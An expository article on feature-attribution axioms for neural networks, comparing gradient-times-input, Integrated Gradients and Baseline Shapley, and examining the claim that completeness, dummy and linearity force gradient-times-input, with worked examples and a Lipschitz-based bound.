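# Do the Standard Axioms for Feature Attribution Force Gradient-Times-Input?

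## What are gradient-times-input and the axioms for attribution methods?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method gives each feature of the input, such as a pixel of an image or an entry on a loan application, a numerical score meant to represent how much it contributed to the prediction. We can treat a trained neural network as a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns one number. A classifier returns one number per class, so the analyst picks a class, say "fireboat", and takes $f$ to be the output for that class.

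Attribution is a form of post hoc explanation, in which an analyst applies a separate tool to a finished model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, but nobody yet knows how to do this for large networks. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation tools. Feature attribution was the most popular class, at 70.6% of respondents, who named 16 techniques within it. Respondents more often chose their method for ease of implementation (52.9%) or popularity (47.1%) than for rigorous research backing (29.4%).

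It is hard to test which of the 16 techniques are any good. If a method highlights the water instead of the boat, the method may be at fault, or the network may really have relied on the water. To get around this problem, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) listed properties, or axioms, that any reasonable method should have, and then looked for a method that has them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argued that these axioms are too restrictive, because every method that meets them gives scores similar to those of a very simple formula, the gradient multiplied by the input.

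### From coefficients to gradients

The formula comes from linear models, where attribution is easy. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

Suppose the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The model predicts 115,000. Multiplying each coefficient by the amount invested splits this total into 105,000 for the first investment and 10,000 for the second. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second score, but this is a slip, because the scores would then add up to less than the paper's own total.) Ranking by coefficient alone would put the second investment first, since its coefficient is 10 and the first investment's is 1.05.

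Both rankings are right, for different purposes. The coefficients show where to put the next dollar, while the products show where the 115,000 came from. Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients a local attribution and the products a global one. All the methods in dispute here are global.

A deep network has no single coefficient for each feature, but it does have a gradient. This is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_j$, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ moves slightly and the other features stay put. In a linear model the partial derivatives are the coefficients. Putting the derivative at $x$ in the coefficient's place gives gradient-times-input:

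$$\phi_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, observed that multiplying by the input greatly improves the pictures one gets from gradients alone. They also pointed out what the product approximates. Close to $x$, the network nearly coincides with its tangent:

$$f(z) \approx f(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\,(z_j - x_j).$$

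Setting $z = 0$ and rearranging gives $f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_j x_j\, \partial f/\partial x_j(x)$. The scores therefore add up to the tangent's estimate of how much the output would drop if we set the whole input to zero. This estimate is exact for a linear model, which is identical to its tangent, but it can be poor for a network because zero may be far from $x$ and the tangent uses only the slope at $x$.

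### The baseline

Comparing the input with zero is a choice, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made explicit by introducing a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which the method explains the prediction. Their companion piece on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), motivates the baseline by how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The three use an all-black image as the baseline for image networks. They recommend a baseline on which the network's output is close to zero, so that one can read the scores as facts about the input alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. With a baseline, gradient-times-input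 becomes $(x_j - x'_j)\cdot \partial f/\partial x_j(x)$.

A baseline can also fit the explanation to the person who will use it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes an applicant who was refused a loan by a model. If the baseline has the applicant's own age but a different level of education, age gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

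### Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley

Gradient-times-input takes the slope at a single point. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, takes the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The derivative is evaluated at the baseline when $\alpha = 0$ and at the input when $\alpha = 1$. A computer approximates the integral by taking the gradient at many points on the line. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, put the usual number at roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas gradient-times-input needs one.

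Baseline Shapley uses no gradients. It adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Start with every feature at its baseline value. Switch the features to their input values one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula, with $N$ for the set of all features and $f(x_S; x'_{N\setminus S})$ for the output when the features in $S$ have their input values and the rest their baseline values,

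$$\mathrm{BS}_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big[f\big(x_{S\cup\{j\}}; x'_{\text{rest}}\big) - f\big(x_S; x'_{N\setminus S}\big)\Big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ in a random ordering of the features. Calculating the value exactly requires the model's output at $2^d$ mixtures of input and baseline, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

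All three methods agree on the investment model because the slope is the same everywhere and the order of switching makes no difference. Gradient-times-input differs from the other two on the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, which Sarpong and Commey use as a running example, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. Along the straight line from baseline to input, both features equal $\alpha$, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha$, its average is $\tfrac12$, and Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Under Baseline Shapley, the feature that switches first changes nothing and the other raises the output by 1, so averaging over the two orders also gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Gradient-times-input takes both derivatives at $(1,1)$, where they equal 1, and gives $(1, 1)$, which sums to 2 even though the output rose by 1.

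Moving the baseline to $(1,0)$ changes every one of these answers to $(0,1)$, since now only $x_2$ differs between baseline and input.

### The six axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan treated two requirements, sensitivity and implementation invariance, as fundamental. Sensitivity has two parts, so with three further properties there are six in total. Below, $\phi_j(x, f)$ is the score of feature $j$ for model $f$ at input $x$, with the baseline $x'$ held fixed.

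Sensitivity(a) requires that if an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ differ only in feature $j$, and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $\phi_j(x, f) \neq 0$. The axiom was proposed as self-evident, because only feature $j$ changed and so it must have made the difference.

Conversely, the dummy axiom requires that $\phi_j(x, f) = 0$ at every $x$ if changing $x_j$ never changes the output of $f$, whatever the values of the other features. The 2017 paper calls this Sensitivity(b) and again treats it as obvious that a feature with no role in the network deserves no credit. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call the axiom simply Sensitivity. Sundararajan and Najmi add that an auditor checking whether a model ignores a personal attribute would draw the wrong conclusion if the method gave an ignored attribute a nonzero score.

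Implementation invariance requires that attributions not depend on how a network is wired. If $f(z) = g(z)$ for every $z$, then $\phi_j(x, f) = \phi_j(x, g)$ for every $j$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan reason that attribution means assigning credit for the output, a definition that doesn't refer to the network's internals. Two training runs can also produce different weights but the same function, and it would be odd if the explanations then differed. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Deep SHAP can violate the axiom because it applies Shapley's rule layer by layer instead of to the whole network. Suppose two networks compute the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with all inputs 1 and all baselines 0. The network that first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ gets the scores $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac12)$, while the one that first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ gets $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau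 don't need to assume this axiom because they define an attribution method as a rule applied to functions, so two networks that compute the same function are the same object.

Completeness fixes the total:

$$\sum_{j=1}^d \phi_j(x, f) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The axiom is attractive because it makes the scores account for the whole prediction, with nothing counted twice. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan think this matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and less when they only want the top label. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that we cannot drop the baseline and require the scores to add up to $f(x)$ instead. If $f$ always returns 5, no feature affects the output, so the dummy axiom requires every score to be zero, and the scores add up to 0 rather than 5.

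The 2017 paper presents completeness as a strengthening of Sensitivity(a), because if only feature $j$ differs from the baseline and the output changes, the whole change must be attributed to $j$. This step also requires that a feature equal to its baseline value scores zero. Otherwise a method could assign the change to an unchanged feature. Sarpong and Commey list this assumption as a separate axiom, missingness. All three methods described above satisfy it, so for them completeness does imply Sensitivity(a).

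Linearity concerns models that are weighted sums of other models:

$$\phi_j(x, af + bg) = a\,\phi_j(x, f) + b\,\phi_j(x, g).$$

The aim is to preserve any linear structure a network has. For example, a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so Sundararajan and Najmi expect a feature's score for the forest to be the average of its scores for the trees.

Finally, symmetry preservation requires that $\phi_i(x, f) = \phi_j(x, f)$ whenever swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes the output of $f$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$. The companion post defends the axiom with the question "Why should two symmetric variables be blamed differently?" The condition on the values is essential because the function $x_1 + x_2$ is symmetric, but at the input $(3, 1)$ with baseline zero the sensible scores are 3 and 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that a stronger axiom, which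 requires equal scores whatever the input values, contradicts completeness, dummy and linearity taken together.

### Where gradient-times-input fails

Gradient-times-input meets four of the six axioms. Partial derivatives depend only on the function, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. The derivative of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their derivatives, so attributions combine in the same way. A feature that never affects the output has derivative zero and therefore gets zero attribution. Interchangeable features with equal values have equal derivatives, so they get equal attributions.

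It breaks Sensitivity(a) and completeness, as a network with a single input shows. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

which rises in step with $x$ up to $x = 1$ and then stays flat at 1. Take the baseline 0 and the input 2. The output goes from $f(0) = 0$ to $f(2) = 1$. At $x = 2$, however, the function is flat, so the derivative is 0 and the score is $2 \times 0 = 0$. The only feature there is has changed the output from 0 to 1 and receives no credit. Integrated Gradients does better here. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is $\tfrac12$ and the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. Baseline Shapley gives $f(2) - f(0) = 1$ directly.

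Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it occurs in full-sized networks too. The companion post examines an image that the Inception network classifies as a fireboat with an output of 0.999961. The gradient-times-input scores for that image add up to about 0.000046. As the image brightens from black, the output levels off by about a fifth of full brightness, so the gradient at the original image is tiny. The pixels it picked out were below a bridge and looked irrelevant to the boat.

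Shrikumar and colleagues had already found the same weakness inside a network. In their example, the output falls from 0.5 at the reference input to 0.1 at the actual input because a hidden ReLU switches off. An inactive ReLU has slope zero, so both features get a gradient of zero even though together they caused the fall.

Integrated Gradients is complete because of the chain rule. At each point on the line, the sum $\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,\partial f/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the output changes with $\alpha$, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$. The reason is simpler for Baseline Shapley. In any one order of switching, the successive changes in output add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and averaging over orders doesn't change that total. Baseline Shapley is also implementation invariant, because it uses only the outputs of $f$. The table follows Hesse and colleagues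 for the two gradient methods and Sundararajan and Najmi for Baseline Shapley.

| Axiom | Gradient-times-input | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | no | yes | yes |
| Dummy, or Sensitivity(b) | yes | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | no | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry preservation | yes | yes | yes |

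### Two readings of "forced"

The claim that the axioms force gradient-times-input is odd, because gradient-times-input does not satisfy them. The saturation example has only one feature, so completeness alone fixes its score at 1, but gradient-times-input gives 0. Taimeskhanov and Garreau work with smooth functions, and this function has a corner at $x = 1$, but rounding off the corner changes nothing at 0 or at 2, so both scores stay the same.

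The answer depends on whether "force" means exactly or approximately. The axioms force gradient-times-input exactly if every method that meets them returns it, which is true only for a narrow class of functions, with linear models the clearest example. They force it approximately if every such method returns something close enough that the difference can be ignored. Whether this is true depends on how sharply the function curves and on which method one uses.

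## How does gradient-times-input follow from the axioms?

The derivation needs completeness, dummy and linearity, three of the six axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau first work out the scores for functions that depend on a single feature. They then write an arbitrary smooth function as a sum of such functions plus a remainder, and add up the scores.

### Functions of one feature

Suppose the output depends on feature $j$ alone, so that $f(z) = g(z_j)$ for some function $g$ of one number. (Here $z$ stands for any input, and $x$ for the input whose prediction we want to explain.) Proposition 2.1 of their paper states that every method satisfying completeness and dummy must give

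$$\phi_j(x, f) = g(x_j) - g(x'_j), \qquad \phi_k(x, f) = 0 \ \text{ for every other feature } k.$$

Changing any feature other than $j$ doesn't change the output, so the dummy axiom sets the scores of all those features to zero. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which here is $g(x_j) - g(x'_j)$. Only feature $j$ can have a nonzero score, so it receives the whole amount. This proof works for any $g$, smooth or not. If $g$ is constant, the output depends on no feature, so every feature gets a score of zero.

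Linearity extends the result to sums of one-feature functions. If $f(z) = g_1(z_1) + \dots + g_d(z_d)$, the scores for $f$ are the sums of the scores for the separate pieces. Only $g_j$ contributes to feature $j$'s score, which is therefore $g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j)$. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, six years before the axioms were applied to neural networks. They were interested in business questions, such as why a firm's spending rose from one quarter to the next. Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and every other method that satisfies the three axioms give the same scores for sums of one-feature functions.

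Those scores often differ from gradient-times-input. For $f(z) = z^2$ with input 1 and baseline 0, the axioms force the score $1^2 - 0^2 = 1$. The slope at 1 is 2, so gradient-times-input gives 2. The curve gets steeper between 0 and 1, so its slope at 1 is greater than its average slope over that interval. For $z^k$ with higher powers $k$, the forced score is still 1, but gradient-times-input gives $k$.

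The error can also change which feature ranks highest. For $f(z) = z_1^2 + 1.5\,z_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline zero, every method that satisfies the axioms gives $(1, 1.5)$. Gradient-times-input gives $(2, 1.5)$, which wrongly ranks $z_1$ above $z_2$.

One can say precisely when the forced score and gradient-times-input agree for a function of one feature. With a zero baseline, write $h(x) = g(x) - g(0)$ for the forced score. Agreement at every input means $h(x) = x\,h'(x)$. The derivative of $h(x)/x$ is $(x\,h'(x) - h(x))/x^2$, which is then zero, so $h(x)/x$ is constant on each side of zero. A smooth function has only one slope at zero, so the two constants are equal and $g$ is a straight line. (The ReLU also qualifies, because its only corner is at zero.)

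### The tangent and the remainder

Most functions are not sums of one-feature functions, but every tangent is. This is the idea behind Lemma 2.1. Pick any point $x_0$ at which $f$ has a gradient, and write $f$ as its tangent at $x_0$ plus a remainder $R$:

$$f(z) = f(x_0) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0)\,\big(z_j - (x_0)_j\big) + R(z).$$

This equation defines $R$, so it holds exactly for every $z$. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that do not contain $z$ gives

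$$f(z) = \underbrace{f(x_0) - \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0)\,(x_0)_j}_{\text{constant}} + \sum_j \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0)\,z_j}_{\text{feature } j \text{ only}} + R(z).$$

By linearity, the scores for $f$ are the sums of the scores for these pieces. The constant contributes nothing. The piece containing $z_j$ is a function of one feature, so by Proposition 2.1 it gives feature $j$ the slope times $x_j - x'_j$ and gives the other features zero. We know nothing yet about the scores for $R$, so they stay in the formula as they are:

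$$\phi_j(x, f) = (x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0) + \phi_j(x, R).$$

Taimeskhanov and Garreau write this for all features at once as $\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. We call the first part the main term. If $x_0$ is the input $x$ itself, the main term is gradient-times-input.

Applied to $z^2$ at 1, the lemma uses the tangent $2z - 1$ and the remainder $(z-1)^2$. The main term is 2. The remainder is a function of one feature, so its score is $(1-1)^2 - (0-1)^2 = -1$. The two add up to 1, the forced score. The remainder's score is half the size of the main term here, which is too large to ignore.

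The proof relies on the method's scores for functions that are not trained models, namely constants, single coordinates and remainders. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cover this in their statement of linearity, which requires a method that gives scores for two models to also give scores for every weighted sum of them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines a network as a function with outputs between 0 and 1, but any tangent with a nonzero slope eventually leaves that range, so the lemma needs a wider class of functions.

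It would also sometimes fail in economics, where researchers developed many of these axioms for sharing the cost of a joint project. There, the cost must not decrease when someone demands more. Attribution drops this restriction, as Sun and Sundararajan point out. Under the restriction, one could not always split off a tangent, because the remainder may decrease even when $f$ increases. For example, the remainder $(z-1)^2$ decreases as $z$ goes from 0 to 1.

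### Where the result is exact

An affine function, $f(z) = b + w_1z_1 + \dots + w_dz_d$, coincides with its tangent. The remainder is then zero everywhere, and so are its scores. What is left is

$$\phi_j(x, f) = w_j\,(x_j - x'_j).$$

With a zero baseline this is $w_jx_j$, which is gradient-times-input. The strong claim is therefore true for affine models, where every method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity exactly equals gradient-times-input.

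For linear models, the axioms imply that a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value, which few people would find surprising. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes attribution as having a canonical definition for linear models, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that practitioners regularly multiply coefficients by feature values to debug predictions.

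The agreement also extends to methods that do not satisfy all the axioms. Ancona and colleagues proved that three other methods give $w_jx_j$ on a linear model. Two of them, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, pass the output backwards through the network layer by layer, using modified versions of the chain rule. The modifications have no effect in a linear model, which leaves the ordinary chain rule. The third, Occlusion-1, sets one feature to zero and records how much the output drops. In a linear model all the other terms cancel, so the drop is $w_jx_j$. But *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows that DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance on deep networks, so methods that agree on linear models can still differ in important ways on other models.

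### The expansion point is free

The lemma doesn't require $x_0$ to be the input. The product $f(z) = z_1z_2$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, shows how much the choice of $x_0$ matters. The gradient at $x_0 = (p, q)$ is $(q, p)$, and both features change by 1 between baseline and input, so the main term is also $(q, p)$. By completeness, the remainder's scores sum to $R(x) - R(x')$, which is shown in the last column.

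| Expansion point $x_0$ | Tangent | Main term | Remainder $R(z)$ | Sum of the remainder's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, the input | $z_1 + z_2 - 1$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(z_1 - 1)(z_2 - 1)$ | $-1$ |
| $(0,0)$, the baseline | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ | $z_1z_2$ | $1$ |
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac12z_1 + \tfrac12z_2 - \tfrac14$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(z_1 - \tfrac12)(z_2 - \tfrac12)$ | $0$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $z_2$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(z_1 - 1)\,z_2$ | $0$ |

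The lemma is true in every row. We can make the main term any pair of numbers between 0 and 1 by moving $x_0$ around the unit square. So the reasoning that connects the axioms to gradient-times-input connects them equally well to a method that assigns zero to both features.

The output rose by exactly 1, so completeness rules out the main terms in the first two rows as final answers. It allows both of the last two rows, which each add up to 1. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley return $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A rule that always switches feature 1 to its input value first, and then feature 2, returns $(0, 1)$, because the first switch does not change the output. That rule also satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity. Symmetry preservation excludes it, but the lemma does not use that axiom.

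A standard choice of $x_0$ can give an answer that is far off, as an example from Sun and Sundararajan shows. A firm buys a good abroad, and its bill is the product of the amount, the price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, about 50% more than the actual change.

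The slopes at the initial values also give the wrong total, since 1, 44 and 2 add up to 47. The slopes at the halfway point give 84.625, which is close but not exact, although the halfway point was exact for $z_1z_2$. Sun and Sundararajan conclude that no systematic choice of a single point works. The mean value theorem guarantees that some point on the straight line from baseline to input gives the right total, but its location depends on the function. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the point is 0.5 for $z^2$ and about 0.58 for $z^3$.

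Saturation makes the choice of $x_0$ look especially arbitrary. In the example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the forced score is 1. The main term is 0 if we use the slope at the input and 2 if we use the slope at the baseline. Both are off by 1, so this example gives no reason to prefer the gradient at the input.

Sometimes the function cannot be expanded at the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider $\max(z_1, z_2)$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line through these points, so neither Integrated Gradients nor gradient-times-input is defined. The function can be expanded at $(1,0)$, which gives the main term $(1,0)$, or at $(0,1)$, which gives $(0,1)$.

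### Any coefficients would do

The freedom goes further than the choice of $x_0$. Take any list of numbers $w_1, \dots, w_d$, whether or not it is the gradient of $f$ anywhere, and write

$$f(z) = \sum_j w_jz_j + \Big(f(z) - \sum_j w_jz_j\Big).$$

The same steps as before give $\phi_j(x, f) = w_j(x_j - x'_j)$ plus the score of the bracketed term. The proof never uses the fact that the coefficients are slopes. It only adds and subtracts the same linear function, which works with any coefficients.

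The gradient is special only if using it makes the remainder's scores small. There is some reason to expect this, since the tangent is the best linear approximation to $f$ near $x_0$. But the three axioms don't limit how a method's scores grow with the size of the function it explains, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau must add an assumption about that growth to bound the remainder's scores.

Gradient-times-input satisfies the lemma, even though it violates completeness. If we expand $f$ at the input, the tangent has the same gradient as $f$ there, so the remainder has zero gradient and gradient-times-input gives it a score of zero for every feature. Both sides of the lemma's identity then equal the gradient-times-input attribution of $f$.

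This is possible because the proof applies completeness only to constants and straight lines, where gradient-times-input is complete. A method that satisfies completeness everywhere has to give the remainder scores that add up to

$$R(x) - R(x') = f(x) - f(x') - \sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x),$$

which is exactly the amount by which gradient-times-input misses the total. So whenever gradient-times-input fails completeness at some input, every method that satisfies the axioms must differ from it there. The lemma alone does not tell us how such a method divides the correction among the features.

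### Dropping one axiom at a time

Even for linear models, the result depends on all three axioms. A standard way to show that an axiom is needed is to find a rule that satisfies the other two but returns different scores. *ESENSC* (2026), which proposes a faster alternative to the Shapley-based method SHAP, applies this test to its own five axioms and finds, for each one, a rule that breaks only that axiom.

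In the investment model from the previous section, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, the first investment is 100,000 dollars, the second is 1,000 and the baseline is zero. If we add a third investment of 500 dollars, the model ignores it and still predicts 115,000.

| Axiom dropped | Rule | First | Second | Third (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Coefficient times amount | 105,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
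| Dummy | Equal split among all features | 38,333 | 38,333 | 38,333 |
| Completeness | The bare gradient | 1.05 | 10 | 0 |
| Linearity | Equal split among the features $f$ depends on | 57,500 | 57,500 | 0 |

**Dummy.** The equal split gives every feature $(f(x) - f(x'))/d$. These scores add up to the right total and combine correctly when one adds or rescales models, but each feature gets the same score regardless of how it affects the output.

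Game theorists have studied this rule for decades as a way of dividing money among the members of a group. They call it equal division, and they call completeness "efficiency" and dummy the "null player property". Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the null player property. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null player neutrality in TU-games*, ask what happens if one weakens the null player property and keeps the rest. Their replacement lets a member who contributes nothing receive a payment, provided that the payment depends only on the group's total and not on how the other members produced it. The rules that then qualify are exactly

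$$\alpha \cdot \text{equal division} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{Shapley},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any real number. The full null player property forces $\alpha = 0$. In the investment model, $\alpha = \tfrac12$ would give 71,667, 24,167 and 19,167, so the investment that the model ignores would receive a sixth of the total.

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues weaken the axiom because, applied to a society, it would justify denying unemployed people any share of national income. This moral objection has little force for attribution, since features have no needs.

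Strengthening the dummy axiom also causes problems. A local version would require a feature to score zero whenever the output does not depend on it near the input, even if it does elsewhere. Gradient-times-input satisfies this version automatically, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that it contradicts completeness. In the saturation example, the output is flat around $x = 2$, so the local axiom requires a score of 0, while completeness requires 1. Sun and Sundararajan use an intermediate version, which requires a zero score when the output does not depend on the feature anywhere in the box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both satisfy it because they use only the model's behavior inside that box.

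Without completeness, linearity and dummy give $\phi_j(x, f) = w_j\,c_j$ for a linear model, where $c_j$ is the score that the method gives feature $j$ for the model $f(z) = z_j$. They leave $c_j$ open. Setting $c_j = 1$ gives the bare gradient, and setting $c_j = 0$ gives every feature a score of zero in every linear model. Completeness, applied to $f(z) = z_j$, fixes $c_j$ at $x_j - x'_j$, which is the "times input" factor in gradient-times-input.

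Whether the attribution should include the input factor depends on the question. The gradient alone shows where to put the next dollar, as the previous section explained, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves call the coefficients a natural attribution for a linear model when they set out their alternative to the axioms. Someone who wants to know where to put the next dollar has no reason to accept completeness, which the derivation requires.

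**Linearity.** The last rule in the table divides the output change equally among the features $f$ depends on. It satisfies completeness and dummy but fails linearity. It gives the first investment 105,000 for the model $1.05\,x_1$ and 0 for the model $10\,x_2$, so linearity requires 105,000 for their sum, but the rule gives 57,500. The rule is also too sensitive to small changes in the model. If the third investment had a coefficient of one millionth, its score would jump from 0 to about 38,333.

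The derivation needs only additivity, a weaker property than linearity, which requires the scores for $f + g$ to be the scores for $f$ plus the scores for $g$. This is enough because Proposition 2.1 already covers the function $w_jz_j$ with its coefficient in place. Sun and Sundararajan likewise assume additivity rather than linearity. Additivity suffices only because the dummy axiom is so strong. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues show that it no longer suffices under their weaker dummy axiom by constructing an additive rule that does not belong to their family.

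Linearity is also the axiom whose use here is easiest to dispute, because it is meant to preserve structure that the model already has. Sun and Sundararajan have in mind a system of independent processes whose outputs add up, so that one can attribute each process separately. Here the analyst splits a trained network into a tangent and a remainder, which are not separate parts of the network, and also chooses $x_0$.

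This objection is hard to make if one accepts implementation invariance. A second network could compute the tangent in one branch and the remainder in another, then add them, so that the split is actually part of the network. Because it would compute the same function as the original, it would have to receive the same scores. Blocking the derivation at this step therefore requires giving up either linearity or the idea that attributions depend only on the function.

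## How close to gradient-times-input does the argument keep a method?

The lemma splits a method's scores into a main term and the scores of the remainder, but gives no information about the remainder's scores. Theorem 2.1 of Taimeskhanov and Garreau's paper bounds their size. The bound requires one assumption beyond completeness, dummy and linearity, and depends on two numbers, one describing the model and one describing the method.

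### The theorem and its proof

All inputs here lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, so every feature has a value between 0 and 1. The norm $\|v\|$ of a list of numbers $v$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a function $g$, $\|g\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value that $g$ takes in the cube.

The number that describes the model is its curvature, $M$, which is the largest operator norm of the Hessian of $f$ anywhere in the cube. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its operator norm at a point is the fastest rate, over all directions, at which the gradient changes as one moves away from that point. A linear model has $M = 0$ because its gradient never changes. The product $z_1z_2$ has $M = 1$. For example, moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ covers a distance of $\sqrt2$ and changes the gradient from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, also a distance of $\sqrt2$.

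The method's number, $L$, comes from the extra assumption. Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that the method is Lipschitz continuous in the model, meaning that for each input $x$ there is a constant $L$ with

$$\|\phi(x, f) - \phi(x, g)\| \le L\,\|f - g\|_\infty$$

for all bounded functions $f$ and $g$. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than 0.01, their scores differ by at most $0.01L$. The constant may depend on the input but not on the models. If it could depend on them, almost any method would qualify.

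The theorem states that if $f$ is twice continuously differentiable, then for every expansion point $x_0$ in the cube,

$$\big\|\phi(x, f) - \nabla f(x_0)\odot(x - x')\big\| \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}.$$

With $x_0 = x$, the left side is the distance between the method's scores and gradient-times-input.

The proof is short. By the lemma, the left side equals $\|\phi(x, R)\|$, the norm of the remainder's scores. The function that is zero everywhere has scores of zero, so applying the Lipschitz condition to it and $R$ yields

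$$\|\phi(x, R)\| \le L\,\|R\|_\infty.$$

It remains to limit the size of $R$. Taylor's theorem expresses the remainder at $z$ through the Hessian at some point $y$ between $x_0$ and $z$:

$$R(z) = \tfrac12\,(z - x_0)^\top\,\nabla^2 f(y)\,(z - x_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad |R(z)| \le \tfrac12 M\,\|z - x_0\|^2.$$

Two points in the unit cube are at most $\sqrt d$ apart, so $|R(z)|$ is at most $dM/2$. Multiplying by $L$ gives the theorem.

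The proof is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer the gradient at the input. The same bound holds for the gradient at the baseline, and the theorem's best bound is for the gradient at the center of the cube, a fixed point that does not depend on the input. Every point of the cube is within $\sqrt d/2$ of the center, so choosing the center as $x_0$ reduces the bound to $LdM/8$.

### How large is the bound?

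The product $z_1z_2$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, is a convenient test because all the quantities are easy to calculate. Baseline Shapley's score for the first feature of any function $f$ is

$$\tfrac12\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\big],$$

and the second feature's score has the same form with the roles of the features swapped. Squaring and adding the two scores gives

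$$\tfrac12\big[f(1,1) - f(0,0)\big]^2 + \tfrac12\big[f(1,0) - f(0,1)\big]^2.$$

If the outputs of $f$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, each bracket is at most 2 in size, so the sum is at most 4 and the norm of the scores is at most 2. The function $2z_1 - 1$ reaches this limit, with scores $(2, 0)$, so $L = 2$. With $d = 2$ and $M = 1$, the theorem's bound is $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 1/2 = 2$.

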